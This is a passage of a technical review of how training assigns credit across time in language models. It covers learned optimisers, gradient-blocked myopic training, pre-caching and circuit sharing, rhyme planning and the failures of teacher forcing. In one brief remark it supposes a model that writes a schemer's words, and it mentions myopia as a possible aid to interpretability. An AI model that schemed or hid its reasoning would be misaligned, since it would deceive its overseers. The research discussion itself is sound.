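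That successor, described in *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), leaves the learning rate and its schedule to the user and rescales every update to a standard size. Its meta-training used persistent evolution strategies on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps and took 4.5 GPU-hours. It still outperformed VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam, when training an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times the length of the longest meta-training run. It also remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion weights.

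Celo2's success over long runs fits the analysis by Wu and colleagues. A good direction for an update may be much the same in runs of 2,000 and 50,000 steps, but the right time to lower the learning rate differs. Celo2's design removes most of the learned optimiser's control over step size, which is the main source of short-horizon bias. No one has tested this explanation directly by varying only the length of the meta-training runs, and the rescaling may also help for other reasons.

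Short horizons remain a problem in meta-training. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that starting every trial from random weights uses too much computation on early steps, which the optimiser soon learns to handle, and too little on the later ones where it fails. Their method, ELO, saves the state at which a trial reached its lowest loss and starts 80% of new trials from such a state. This change alone made meta-training unstable, so the learned optimiser also begins by imitating a hand-designed one and gradually takes over.

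With ELO, a simple learned optimiser trained a vision transformer to 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, compared with 32.1% without ELO and 74.0% for AdamW. In a separate test on a small language model, the imitation part of ELO gave a large improvement on its own, and the other part, restarting from saved states, added an advantage that grew later in training.

ELO applied to Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser, on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights it still beat AdamW but lost to Muon. Huang and colleagues meta-trained it on only four tiny image tasks, and they report that it transfers less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed optimisers.

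## How later tokens train earlier positions in a transformer

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token of a text. In a transformer, this training can also teach the model to prepare for tokens after the next one, because the loss at each position also corrects the computation at earlier positions. This is possible even though each loss scores a single prediction, which makes the training look even more short-sighted than tuning a learning rate on five-step runs.

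A transformer passes every position of a text through a stack of layers. At each layer, a position has a vector called its hidden state, from which the network computes a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the query at position *j* with the keys at all positions up to *j* and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the hidden state at *j*. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. No position can attend to later ones, so information only moves forwards.

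Gradients flow backwards through attention. When position 100 attends to position 0, the gradient from the loss at position 100 can correct the computation that produced the hidden state at position 0, without passing through the 99 positions in between. In a recurrent network, the same correction would have to pass through every step and might vanish on the way. In a transformer, the length of the route depends on the number of layers, not on the distance between positions. The signal can still be weak because it is proportional to the attention weight, so a position that receives little attention from later ones gets almost no correction from them. But unless engineers stop gradients between segments of the text, the credit horizon covers the whole context window.

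### One gradient term for each pair of positions

Suppose that each position *i* had its own copy of the weights, *θ_i*. The loss at position *j*, written *ℓ_j*, would then depend on the copies at positions 1 to *j*. A real transformer uses the same weights everywhere, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients for all the copies:

*∇L = Σ_i ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_i + Σ_i Σ_{j>i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j*

For a text with three predictions, the terms form a triangle:

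| Computation at | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Diagonal | Off-diagonal | Off-diagonal |
| Position 2 | None | Diagonal | Off-diagonal |
| Position 3 | None | None | Diagonal |

The diagonal terms train each position to make its own prediction, and the off-diagonal terms train it to help with predictions at later positions. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey et al., 2026) divides the gradient the same way and calls the two parts "prediction" and "state".

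A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, but these counts don't show which group has more effect. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compared the size of each group's contribution to the gradient over the training of Pythia-410M, an open language model with public checkpoints. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied short-horizon bias.) The diagonal part was consistently larger. The off-diagonal part may still produce features that the diagonal part never would.

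### Training without the later losses

Later positions use information from earlier hidden states. Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for why that information is there. In pre-caching, the model computes features because they will help later predictions, even though they do not help the present one. Breadcrumbs are features computed for the present prediction that happen to help later ones. Suppose a model reads "Anna" in a story and identifies Anna as a person, which makes "smiled" a more likely next word. If the same feature later helps it predict "she", that feature is a breadcrumb. If the model also kept a count of the characters so far, which did not help predict the next word but later helped it predict "the three of them", that would be pre-caching.

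To separate the two, Wu and colleagues remove the off-diagonal terms during training. They call this myopic training, though "gradient-blocked training" would be more literal. Each position can still attend to all earlier ones, but gradients from its loss no longer flow back through their hidden states. The nearest equivalent in a recurrent network is BPTT truncated to one step.

The consequences differ, however, because a transformer doesn't have to store its input in a state. In the corridor, a recurrent agent that never stored the cue can't use it at the junction, but a gradient-blocked transformer still has the cue in its context window and can learn to look it up there. The loss at the junction can't train it to compute something from the cue at step 0 for use at step 100. Gradient blocking therefore tests whether a model prepares for later steps much more than whether it forgets earlier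 ones.

Formally, Wu and colleagues call the weights *θ̃* myopic if

*θ̃ ∈ argmin_θ Σ_i ℓ_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)*

The last argument is the copy of the weights at position *i*, and the others are the copies that produced the hidden states before it. The condition means that, with those earlier copies held fixed, no other weights would make better present predictions overall. The myopia gap is the lowest loss myopic weights can reach minus the lowest loss any weights can reach.

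Gradient-blocked training provably converges to myopic weights if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, and depends more on the weights at the present position than on those at earlier ones. Neural network losses aren't convex, so in practice the myopia gap is the difference in loss between a model trained with gradient blocking and one trained without it, and it partly reflects how well each kind of training happened to work.

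A small gap also doesn't prove that a normally trained model does little pre-caching. When a model stops preparing, its later predictions get worse, but its present predictions may improve because it can devote all its capacity to them. The gap is the net effect, so a large loss and a large gain could nearly cancel. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate the gain separately and call it the local myopia bonus. They freeze a normally trained model and train a second network of the same design to make only the present prediction, using the frozen model's hidden states for the past. If preparing had greatly reduced the first model's present accuracy, the second should do considerably better.

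### Tasks that require preparation

Wu and colleagues designed a task in which the useful preparation never helps the present prediction. At each of 64 positions, the input is a random number *x_n* and a switch that is on with probability *p*. When the switch is off, the correct output is simply *x_n*. When it is on, the correct output is

*sin(10·x_{n−1}) + sin(10·x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10·x_{n−10})*

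A two-layer transformer can compute the sine of *x_n* in its first layer at position *n*, even though the output at that position never involves that sine. Later positions then only need to add up ten of these sines in their second layer. Otherwise, each would have to collect ten raw numbers and compute a complicated function of all of them in a single layer.

The table gives the loss after division by *p*, which makes the rows comparable. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

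| *p* | Sines that no output uses | Normal training | Gradient-blocked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | About 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | About 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | None | 0.007 | 1.26 |

Normally trained models nearly solved the task, while models trained with blocked gradients did little better than outputting zero. Linear probes, which are linear models fitted to recover a quantity from a hidden state, could recover the sine of the current number from the normal models' first-layer output. The probes couldn't have computed the sine from the number itself, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear correlation. The models learned to compute these sines in advance even at *p* = 0.01, when nine in ten were never used.

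These results show that off-diagonal gradients can build features that diagonal gradients cannot, even though the diagonal part of the gradient was larger in Pythia. We can't tell from them how often ordinary text requires such features, because the task was designed to require them and the transformer had only two layers in which to learn another solution.

Multiplication is a more natural test. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. They wrote the digits of every number in reverse order and padded them with zeros, so that 73 became "3 7 0 0". An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Models trained normally were more accurate than models trained with gradient blocking.

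In a further test, Wu and colleagues took numbers of at most five digits and padded them with zeros to either five or ten places. Predicting another zero takes almost no computation, so a model could use those positions to start on the multiplication. Longer padding improved the normally trained model and made the gradient-blocked one substantially worse. This fits the idea that only normal training trains a model to use the spare positions. They suggest that the gradient-blocked model got worse, rather than staying the same, because a longer input makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

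### The gap on ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a collection of web text. They cut every sequence to 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Gradient-blocked training | 3.40 |
| No access to past hidden states | 5.33 |
| Present prediction only, using the normal model's past | 3.26 |

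Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 under normal training and by 1.93 under gradient-blocked training. The gradient-blocked model therefore got 94% of the benefit of context without learning to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of the information that small language models pass forwards.

The myopia gap of 0.12 still amounts to a perplexity about 13% higher. In an experiment on different text, Monea and colleagues increased a standard transformer from 379 million to 831 million weights, and the loss fell by 0.11. By that measure, gradient blocking raised GPT-2's loss about as much as halving the size of a somewhat larger model would.

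The gap also depended on how much text came before. On a sample from a collection of books, the gradient-blocked model did better than the normal one at the beginning of a sequence, where it could use all its capacity for the current prediction, but it soon fell behind as the preceding text got longer. The sequences were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would keep growing or level off over the thousands of tokens in a modern context window.

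The local myopia bonus was 0.02, so preparing for later tokens seems to have made the normal model only slightly less accurate on its current prediction. The true bonus could be larger, because it is defined by the best possible second network, which training may not have found.

Monea and colleagues tested for the same drawback by changing the architecture so that an extra token follows every token of the text. The extra token makes the prediction, and later positions can attend to it only within a short window (64 positions in most runs). The hidden states of the original tokens stay available to all later positions. The extra tokens can therefore specialise in predicting, and the original tokens in preparing for later predictions. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes, by 0.042 at 53 million weights and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

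Some of that improvement came from the additional computation. A control with the same extra tokens, in which a single stream did both jobs, also beat the standard transformer. The separated model beat the control by about 0.02 at every size, so the growing benefit at larger sizes came from the extra computation, and the disadvantage of combining the two jobs stayed roughly constant. This gap was about as large as the bonus in GPT-2, although the two experiments measure somewhat different things. Both suggest that preparation and prediction compete inside a transformer, but only mildly.

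Larger models may prepare more for later tokens. Wu and colleagues compared normal and gradient-blocked training on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. They found that the gap in loss between the two methods grew with model size from 70 million weights upwards, and that the gap on language benchmarks tended to grow too. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion weights.

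This trend is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 result because the Pythia models started from pretrained checkpoints rather than random weights. Off-diagonal gradients had already shaped those checkpoints before the models trained on 10 million more sequences of 64 tokens. If pre-cached features persisted through this second stage, the measured gap would be too small. If gradient blocking mainly disrupted a model that already relied on those features, the gap could be larger than for a model trained with blocking from the start.

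The training settings also changed with model size. Batches held 512 sequences for the smaller models but only 64 for the largest, so the 2.8-billion-weight model went through eight times as many updates, which could have moved it further from its checkpoint. This can't explain the whole trend, because the gap also grew between 70 million and 160 million weights, where the settings were identical. Establishing how the gap scales would require comparing gradient-blocked and normal training from scratch at billions of weights, and nobody has published such a comparison.

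Other ways of blocking gradients don't necessarily do more harm in larger models. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining (2026)* describes experiments that stop gradients between blocks of layers rather than between positions, so each block learns from its own loss. With four blocks, the penalty shrank for all three designs when the model grew from 125 million to 400 million weights. With two blocks, the penalty rose slightly for two of the designs, and the smallest penalty was 0.027. The lower blocks also did little to prepare features for the blocks above them, which the paper calls "representation myopia". This short-sightedness across layers can occur even when later tokens still train earlier positions.

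### Features learned at other positions

Even gradient-blocked training can lead a model to compute features at positions where they don't help, because all positions share the same weights. If a feature helps predict the next token at some positions, the diagonal terms there train the weights to compute it, and the network then tends to compute it at other positions too. Shared weights probably helped truncated LSTMs with the adding task in the same way.

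Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. They pick one hidden state, at a given position and layer, and divide the gradient into three parts:

- The direct part comes from that position's own loss and passes through the chosen hidden state.
- The pre-cached part comes from later losses and passes through the chosen hidden state.
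- The shared part doesn't pass through that hidden state at all, but changes weights that help compute it.

Running backpropagation with and without a gradient stop at the chosen hidden state gives the three parts, which always add up to the full gradient.

Two toy tasks show what each route can do. In Majority, a two-layer transformer reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then has to predict ten more tokens drawn from whichever were most frequent. In Conditioned Majority, it has to predict the tokens that most often came immediately after an "A". In the natural solution, the first layer marks each position that follows an "A", and the second layer attends to the marked positions. The mark doesn't help predict the next token during the random stretch, because the tokens there are unpredictable.

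Gradient-blocked models solved Majority perfectly but got only 76% on the first answer in Conditioned Majority, compared with 99% for normal training, so shared weights couldn't make up for the missing later losses. To limit circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues also trained models with one set of weights for the random stretch and another for the answers. With normal gradients, these models got 100% on both tasks, which shows that later losses were enough to teach the mark without shared weights.

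The researchers then trained a six-layer transformer to predict legal moves in random games of Othello, a board game in which a piece can matter several moves after a player places it. They used probes to recover the board from the model's hidden states, and counted a piece as useful for the next prediction if flipping it would change the set of legal moves. The probes recovered both useful and useless pieces, but recovered the useful ones better.

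Rofin and colleagues repeated the same training run to find out where these features came from. At each update, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals.

| Part of the gradient | Useful pieces | Useless pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
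| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct gradients had no clear effect on the useless pieces, which explains why the model represents them less well. These pieces got most of their support from the shared part and a smaller amount from the pre-cached part.

The pre-cached row understates how much pre-caching matters in Othello, because the shared part includes everything that bypasses one particular hidden state. When a loss at move 40 trains the computation at move 20, that correction counts as shared when measured from move 12, even though it is an off-diagonal term. Gradient blocking removes all the off-diagonal terms at once, and it did much more damage than the pre-cached row alone would suggest. The gradient-blocked model trained less stably, never reached the normal model's performance, and represented the board much less well. These results come from a single training run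 with a fairly small model.

Circuit sharing also complicates a possible safety benefit of gradient blocking. Wu and colleagues suggest that gradient-blocked models might be easier to understand, because everything they compute at a position would serve the immediate prediction. But the weights are still shared across positions, so such a model can compute a feature at positions where it doesn't help the immediate prediction, and later positions can use that feature.

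Rofin and colleagues then trained tiny language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Normal training reached a loss of 2.53, and gradient-blocked training reached a worse 3.29. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about equally well on both kinds of model, and direct gradients contributed more to those features than pre-cached ones. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the original story, which the models had to infer from 64-token excerpts. In the middle layers, pre-cached gradients contributed more to this feature than direct ones. A small model can apparently learn simple grammar without preparing for later tokens, but tracking its place in a story seems to depend partly on losses at later tokens.

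### Pre-caching and look-ahead in Gemma 2

Repeating the training run of a large model would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues used a different method for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into thousands of components, few of which are active at once. They removed each feature at a token where it was highly active and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their score, *Q*, is the total change in later predictions divided by the change in the next-token prediction. A high *Q* means the feature matters mainly for predicting later tokens.

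Across 14,565 features, *Q* ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. A feature for class and method definitions in code scored highest, and one for web-page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets scored lowest. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes than other features. Code may favour preparation because a programmer opens a structure in one place and has to stay consistent with it many lines later.

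*Q* describes what a feature does in the finished model, not how the model learned it. Rofin and colleagues show that *Q* approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only near the final weights and assuming the model fits its data perfectly. A feature with a high *Q* could have developed through circuit sharing earlier in training.

Rofin and colleagues also tested whether such features explain look-ahead, the finding that the current hidden state can often be used to predict tokens beyond the next one. They trained linear maps to predict up to five tokens ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. Features with a high *Q* contributed less than those with a low *Q*. They regard this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs, which arise because neighbouring predictions need similar features.

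That conclusion is reasonable for what a linear map can read over five tokens, but the high-*Q* features may still do preparatory work. A feature that records that the current position is inside a class definition may be essential for predicting where the definition ends, yet reveal little about the fourth token from now. Whether a model pre-caches is a separate question from whether it can forecast particular words, and evidence that models choose a rhyme in advance bears mostly on forecasting.

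### Why the two language gaps differ

Gradient blocking raised the loss by 0.12 in GPT-2 and by 0.76 on TinyStories. The first figure corresponds to a perplexity about 13% higher, and the second to one more than twice as high. Random variation between runs can't account for this, because the TinyStories losses varied by only about 0.1 or less over ten runs. The experiments differ in several other respects:

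| | GPT-2 experiment | TinyStories experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Text | MS MARCO | Children's stories |
| Layers and width | 12 and 768 | 4 and 128 |
| Training sequences | 4.6 million, seen once | 256,000, seen four times |
| Updates | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Loss, normal training | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Loss, gradient-blocked | 3.40 | 3.29 |

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. Excluding token embeddings, the TinyStories model had under a million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2. If the Pythia trend extends to models this small, the TinyStories model should have had the smaller gap.

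The text may matter more. Stories repeat the same names and objects. A common way to predict a repeated phrase is to find the last time the current word appeared and copy what followed it. Like Conditioned Majority, this takes two attention steps, the first of which marks each position with the token before it. Gradient blocking could make that circuit harder to learn. The marks might still arise as breadcrumbs, because the previous word also helps predict the next one.

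The short training run could also have widened the gap, because a thousand updates may not be enough for a gradient-blocked model to find alternatives to preparation. The blocked model's loss was much higher from very early in training, but Rofin and colleagues did not test whether it would have caught up with more updates.

The two papers also describe blocking the gradient at different points. In the appendix by Wu and colleagues, a later position receives a detached copy of the earlier hidden state and applies the key and value weights to it. The later loss can't send a gradient back to that hidden state, but it can still train those weights. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the network has computed the keys and values. If their code follows this description, later losses don't train the key and value weights either. Their appendix on TinyStories lists the model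 and training settings but not the blocking point.

For example, suppose a lower layer turns the cue *x_0* into a hidden state *u·x_0*, the value weight multiplies this by *v*, and a later position multiplies the result by *r* to output *r·v·u·x_0*.

| Training | Later loss corrects *u* (preparing) | Later loss corrects *v* (making the value) | Later loss corrects *r* (using it) |
|---|---|---|---|
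| Normal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked before keys and values, as in Wu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked after keys and values, as in Rofin and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

With the later block, the key and value weights learn only from cases where a position attends to itself. A value that helps its own position may be quite different from one that helps later positions. The model can still adjust its queries and the layers that process what attention returns, so it can still use earlier tokens. Its perfect score on Majority shows this, but that task requires only an even average over the earlier tokens, not picking out particular ones. On real text, the later block could make it harder for the model to retrieve information from earlier positions as well as to prepare information for later ones. If so, the 0.76 would overstate how much the model depends on pre-caching.

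A controlled comparison would train the same architecture on MS MARCO and TinyStories, with normal training and with gradients blocked at each of the two points. All six combinations would need the same tokeniser, the same number of updates, several random seeds and a separately tuned learning rate. Runs without access to past hidden states would show how much context helps on each kind of text, which is unknown for TinyStories. Longer runs would show whether gradient-blocked models just learn more slowly, and longer sequences would show whether the gap between them and normally trained models keeps growing with the amount of past text.

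If moving the blocking point to before the keys and values cut the TinyStories gap from 0.76 to around 0.1, poorly trained lookup would explain most of the original gap. If the gap stayed large, children's stories would require far more preparation than MS MARCO does, and the GPT-2 result would be a poor guide to language in general.

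## Planning ahead in models trained on the next token

Losses at later tokens can train a transformer to prepare information for them, but in pretraining they never train its choice of words. The model predicts a token, and then the true text continues, whatever the model predicted. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If *p* is a prompt and *r_1, r_2, …* its true continuation, training maximises

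*Σ_i log P(r_i | p, r_1, …, r_{i−1})*

During training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, a method called teacher forcing. When the finished model writes, it reads its own earlier output instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that critics often confuse the two situations. If errors are independent, a model that gets 1% of tokens wrong has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it may still have learned a good plan and merely failed to carry it out. Bachmann and Nagarajan are more worried that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning the plan at all.

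Suppose the agent in the corridor learned this way, from recordings of an expert. At the junction it would guess which way the expert turned, and the recording would then show the correct turn. A wrong guess would raise the loss at that step but never take the agent down the wrong arm of the maze.

### Foresight without consequences

"Myopic" can mean that a model doesn't think about the future, that its training places no value on later accuracy, or that its training ignores the effects of its predictions. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) argues that only the last applies to pretraining. Thinking ahead often improves the present prediction. For example, working out the likely replies helps to predict a strong chess player's next move. Later accuracy also counts in training, because gradients flow back through attention and make pre-caching possible. (Like Wu and colleagues,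 janus found that blocking these gradients hurt performance more in larger models, though in informal experiments reported without figures.) But pretraining is consequence-blind, because the text is already written and the model's predictions can't change what comes next.

In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld gives a toy model of the difference. Each training example has three parts, *x*, *z_1* and *z_2*, and the model has three components:

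- *f* turns *x* into an internal representation *y*.
- *g_1* predicts *z_1* from *y*.
- *g_2* predicts *z_2* from *y* and the true *z_1*.

The loss on *z_1* trains *f* and *g_1*, and the loss on *z_2* trains *f* and *g_2*. Because both losses train *f*, training may reduce accuracy on *z_1* to improve accuracy on *z_2* if *f* has limited capacity. But the loss on *z_2* does not train *g_1*.

Suppose *z_1* is the *x*-th Fibonacci number, *z_2* is the next one, and *g_2* is too small to compute Fibonacci numbers from scratch. For *x* = 10, the answers are 55 and 89. If *g_1* output 55.0000000000034, the decimals would encode the previous number, 34, and *g_2* would only have to add 34 and 55. Teacher forcing will never train *g_1* to do this, because *g_2* receives 55 from the text instead of *g_1*'s output, and the extra digits only make *g_1* less accurate.

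Teacher forcing also doesn't push a model towards text that is easy to continue. Suppose *z_1* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *z_2* is always 0 after a 0 but equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a 1. The best prediction for *z_1* gives each value a probability of 0.5. Favouring 0 would make that prediction worse without changing the loss on *z_2*, because the training text would still contain as many 1s. If *z_2* instead depended on the value the model sampled for *z_1*, favouring 0 would make *z_2* easier to predict, and the total loss would be lowest when the model gave 0 a probability of about 0.66.

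However, training text increasingly includes language model output, so it is no longer fully independent of how such models behave. Consequence-blindness is a property of the training, and janus warns that the resulting model may not share it. Even a model that did share it could write a schemer's words, because it would be predicting the scheming too.

### Rhymes and articles chosen in advance

Oesterheld notes that if predicting *z_1* requires working out *z_2*, then *g_1* will learn to work it out. English has many cases like this. For example, choosing between "a" and "an" requires some information about the word that follows.

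In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a representation inside the model as planning only if it does two things. It must cause the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and lead the model to choose earlier words that suit that later word (backward planning). Predicting a future word from a hidden state with a probe establishes neither, since a probe could also predict the output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

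The best-known example comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they injected a feature for an unrelated planned word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

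The model was proprietary and the method resource-intensive, so outsiders couldn't repeat the work. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) devised a simpler test in *What's the plan?* and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's hidden states at the end of first lines that rhyme with, for example, "pain", and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". Adding 1.5 times this difference at a single position steered the model from the "sick" rhyme to the "pain" rhyme. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed at all. The two exceptions were among the models worst at rhyming.

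This result alone is compatible with very little planning. Changing the hidden state at the last word of a line may only change which sound the model has to match, and the model could still start choosing a rhyme only at the end of the next line. So Maar and colleagues also tested the words in between. They took second lines that each model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and when the lines had been written under steering, the models chose the new rhyme at a similar rate. For example, steering changed Gemma 2 9B's "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

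Steering towards a particular word worked less well. With "night" and "light" as targets, steering changed the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Smaller models may select a sound in advance and the word later.

Steering at the end of a question also changed the answer, and with it the choice of "a" or "an", in all 23 models. A harder test used questions such as "How many keys remain if there were 7 and 4 were lost?", where the model must choose "is" or "are" before it gives the number. When the correct answer was 3, steering Gemma 3 27B towards 1 changed the number in only 9% of cases on average, but in 58% for the question about keys. To test whether the verb alone explained this, Maar and colleagues supplied the word "is" without steering. The model then never answered 1, so the steering must have changed more than the verb.

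Hanna and Ameisen found less backward planning. They studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using features that causally affect the output. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a" on such questions, and only the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Suppressing its features for the planned noun made "an" less likely where it was correct, and amplifying them where a model had failed made "an" more likely.

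The 14-billion-weight model rhymed its couplets about 60% of the time, and steering produced a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote under steering didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. With steering still on, the model produced the new rhyme about as often after its original words as after the new ones. It seems to write most of the line without regard to the ending, then use the first line to find the required sound as the end approaches.

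The two papers may disagree because they measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words in between could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering, which would make a weak contribution from the words in between hard to detect. A small amount of backward planning would fit both results. Gemma 2 9B also appears to look up the rhyme late. In four couplets, two of its attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. These heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mattered mostly near the end of the second.

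In both papers, planning increased with model size. These results probably understate how far ahead frontier models plan, because frontier models are far more capable than any model tested.

### How far the look-ahead reaches

To test look-ahead over stretches longer than a line of verse, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, examined chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. Their method, Tele-Lens, trains a small network on the hidden states at each layer to predict up to eight of the following tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. They applied it to 12 tasks, from common-sense questions to competition mathematics, and to two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-weight model they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning so that its reasoning would be shorter and more decisive.

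In the Parity task, the model has to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The table gives the probability that the probe assigned to the correct final answer as the model worked through the list. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Digits left to count | 7B model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

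Without a chain of thought, models do little better than chance on this task, because a single pass through the network can't do all the counting. Failing to compute the answer at the start of the reasoning is therefore no sign of a short-sighted objective. The limit on a single pass is a less convincing explanation when only one digit remains, because the model could then have computed the answer by looking one digit ahead, and apparently it didn't.

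On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues regard this as a rough impression rather than a plan, because on almost all tasks the early prediction was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told not to reason. Even so, skipping the reasoning whenever the early prediction had high confidence let Qwen3-32B answer 16% of the common-sense questions directly, and its accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. The model never skipped the reasoning on Parity.

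Individual tokens were harder to predict. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell for later tokens. The main exceptions were tasks like Parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Probing Qwen3-32B's hidden states revealed much less.

These figures set a lower limit on look-ahead. The models chose each token partly at random, so even a perfect plan for an argument wouldn't determine the wording five tokens later. The length of the reasoning depends less on wording, but the probes mostly failed to predict that too. They succeeded on Parity, where the length follows the length of the list, but did poorly on a task about finding routes around a cycle, where the model would have had to work out the route in advance to determine the length.

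### A path that next-token training misses

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which teacher forcing prevents a model from learning to look ahead. The input is a graph in which several paths lead away from a start node. The model has to write out the path that leads to a given goal. In this small example, the start is 7 and the goal is 2:

- One path runs 7 → 3 → 9 → 4.
- The other runs 7 → 1 → 6 → 2.

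The model receives the six connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and should output 7, 1, 6, 2. Working backwards makes this easy, since only 6 leads to 2 and only 1 leads to 6. But teacher forcing reveals the path as training goes along:

| True path so far | Next node | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | Tracing the path back from 2 |
| 7, 1 | 6 | Finding the connection that starts at 1 |
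| 7, 1, 6 | 2 | Finding the connection that starts at 6 |

The last two predictions need only a simple lookup, which the model learns quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Once the model has learned it, it can learn to trace the path backwards only from the choice between 3 and 1. That choice gives almost no guidance, because a procedure with one wrong step does no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, the model would have to find the one combination out of 10,000 that works.

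Researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent model, on 200,000 graphs until the models reproduced every training path. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end.

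A gradient cutoff did not cause this failure. The losses on nodes 6 and 2 could have corrected the computation at every earlier position, but they were close to zero once the model could look up those nodes. The task also lacked the short cases that helped recurrent networks learn long dependencies, because all the graphs in a training run had paths of the same length.

Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. When the models wrote the path in reverse, from goal to start, each step required only a lookup, and even small models trained from scratch solved the task. The second change hid the true path during training, so the model had to produce all of it from the graph alone. This was usually too hard to learn, but on some of the easier graphs the models learned the task and solved new examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes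 this remedy as inconsistent but still counts it as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

Ordinary text may contain similar traps. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels learns to resolve a conflict using the backstory it has just read, but not to choose a backstory that sets up a later resolution. They didn't test this. Hanna and Ameisen offer a related explanation for why planning appears only in larger models. A model that fails to foresee "accountant" loses a little accuracy on "an", but the training text then supplies "an" anyway. They suggest that training a model on its own output, as in reinforcement learning, would put more pressure on it to plan.

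### Longer targets

If the next token is too easy a target, training can add a harder one. In multi-token prediction, extra output layers predict the token after next, and sometimes later ones, without seeing the tokens in between. In the graph example, predicting two nodes ahead takes two lookups instead of one. DeepSeek used this method to train its large language model DeepSeek-V3.

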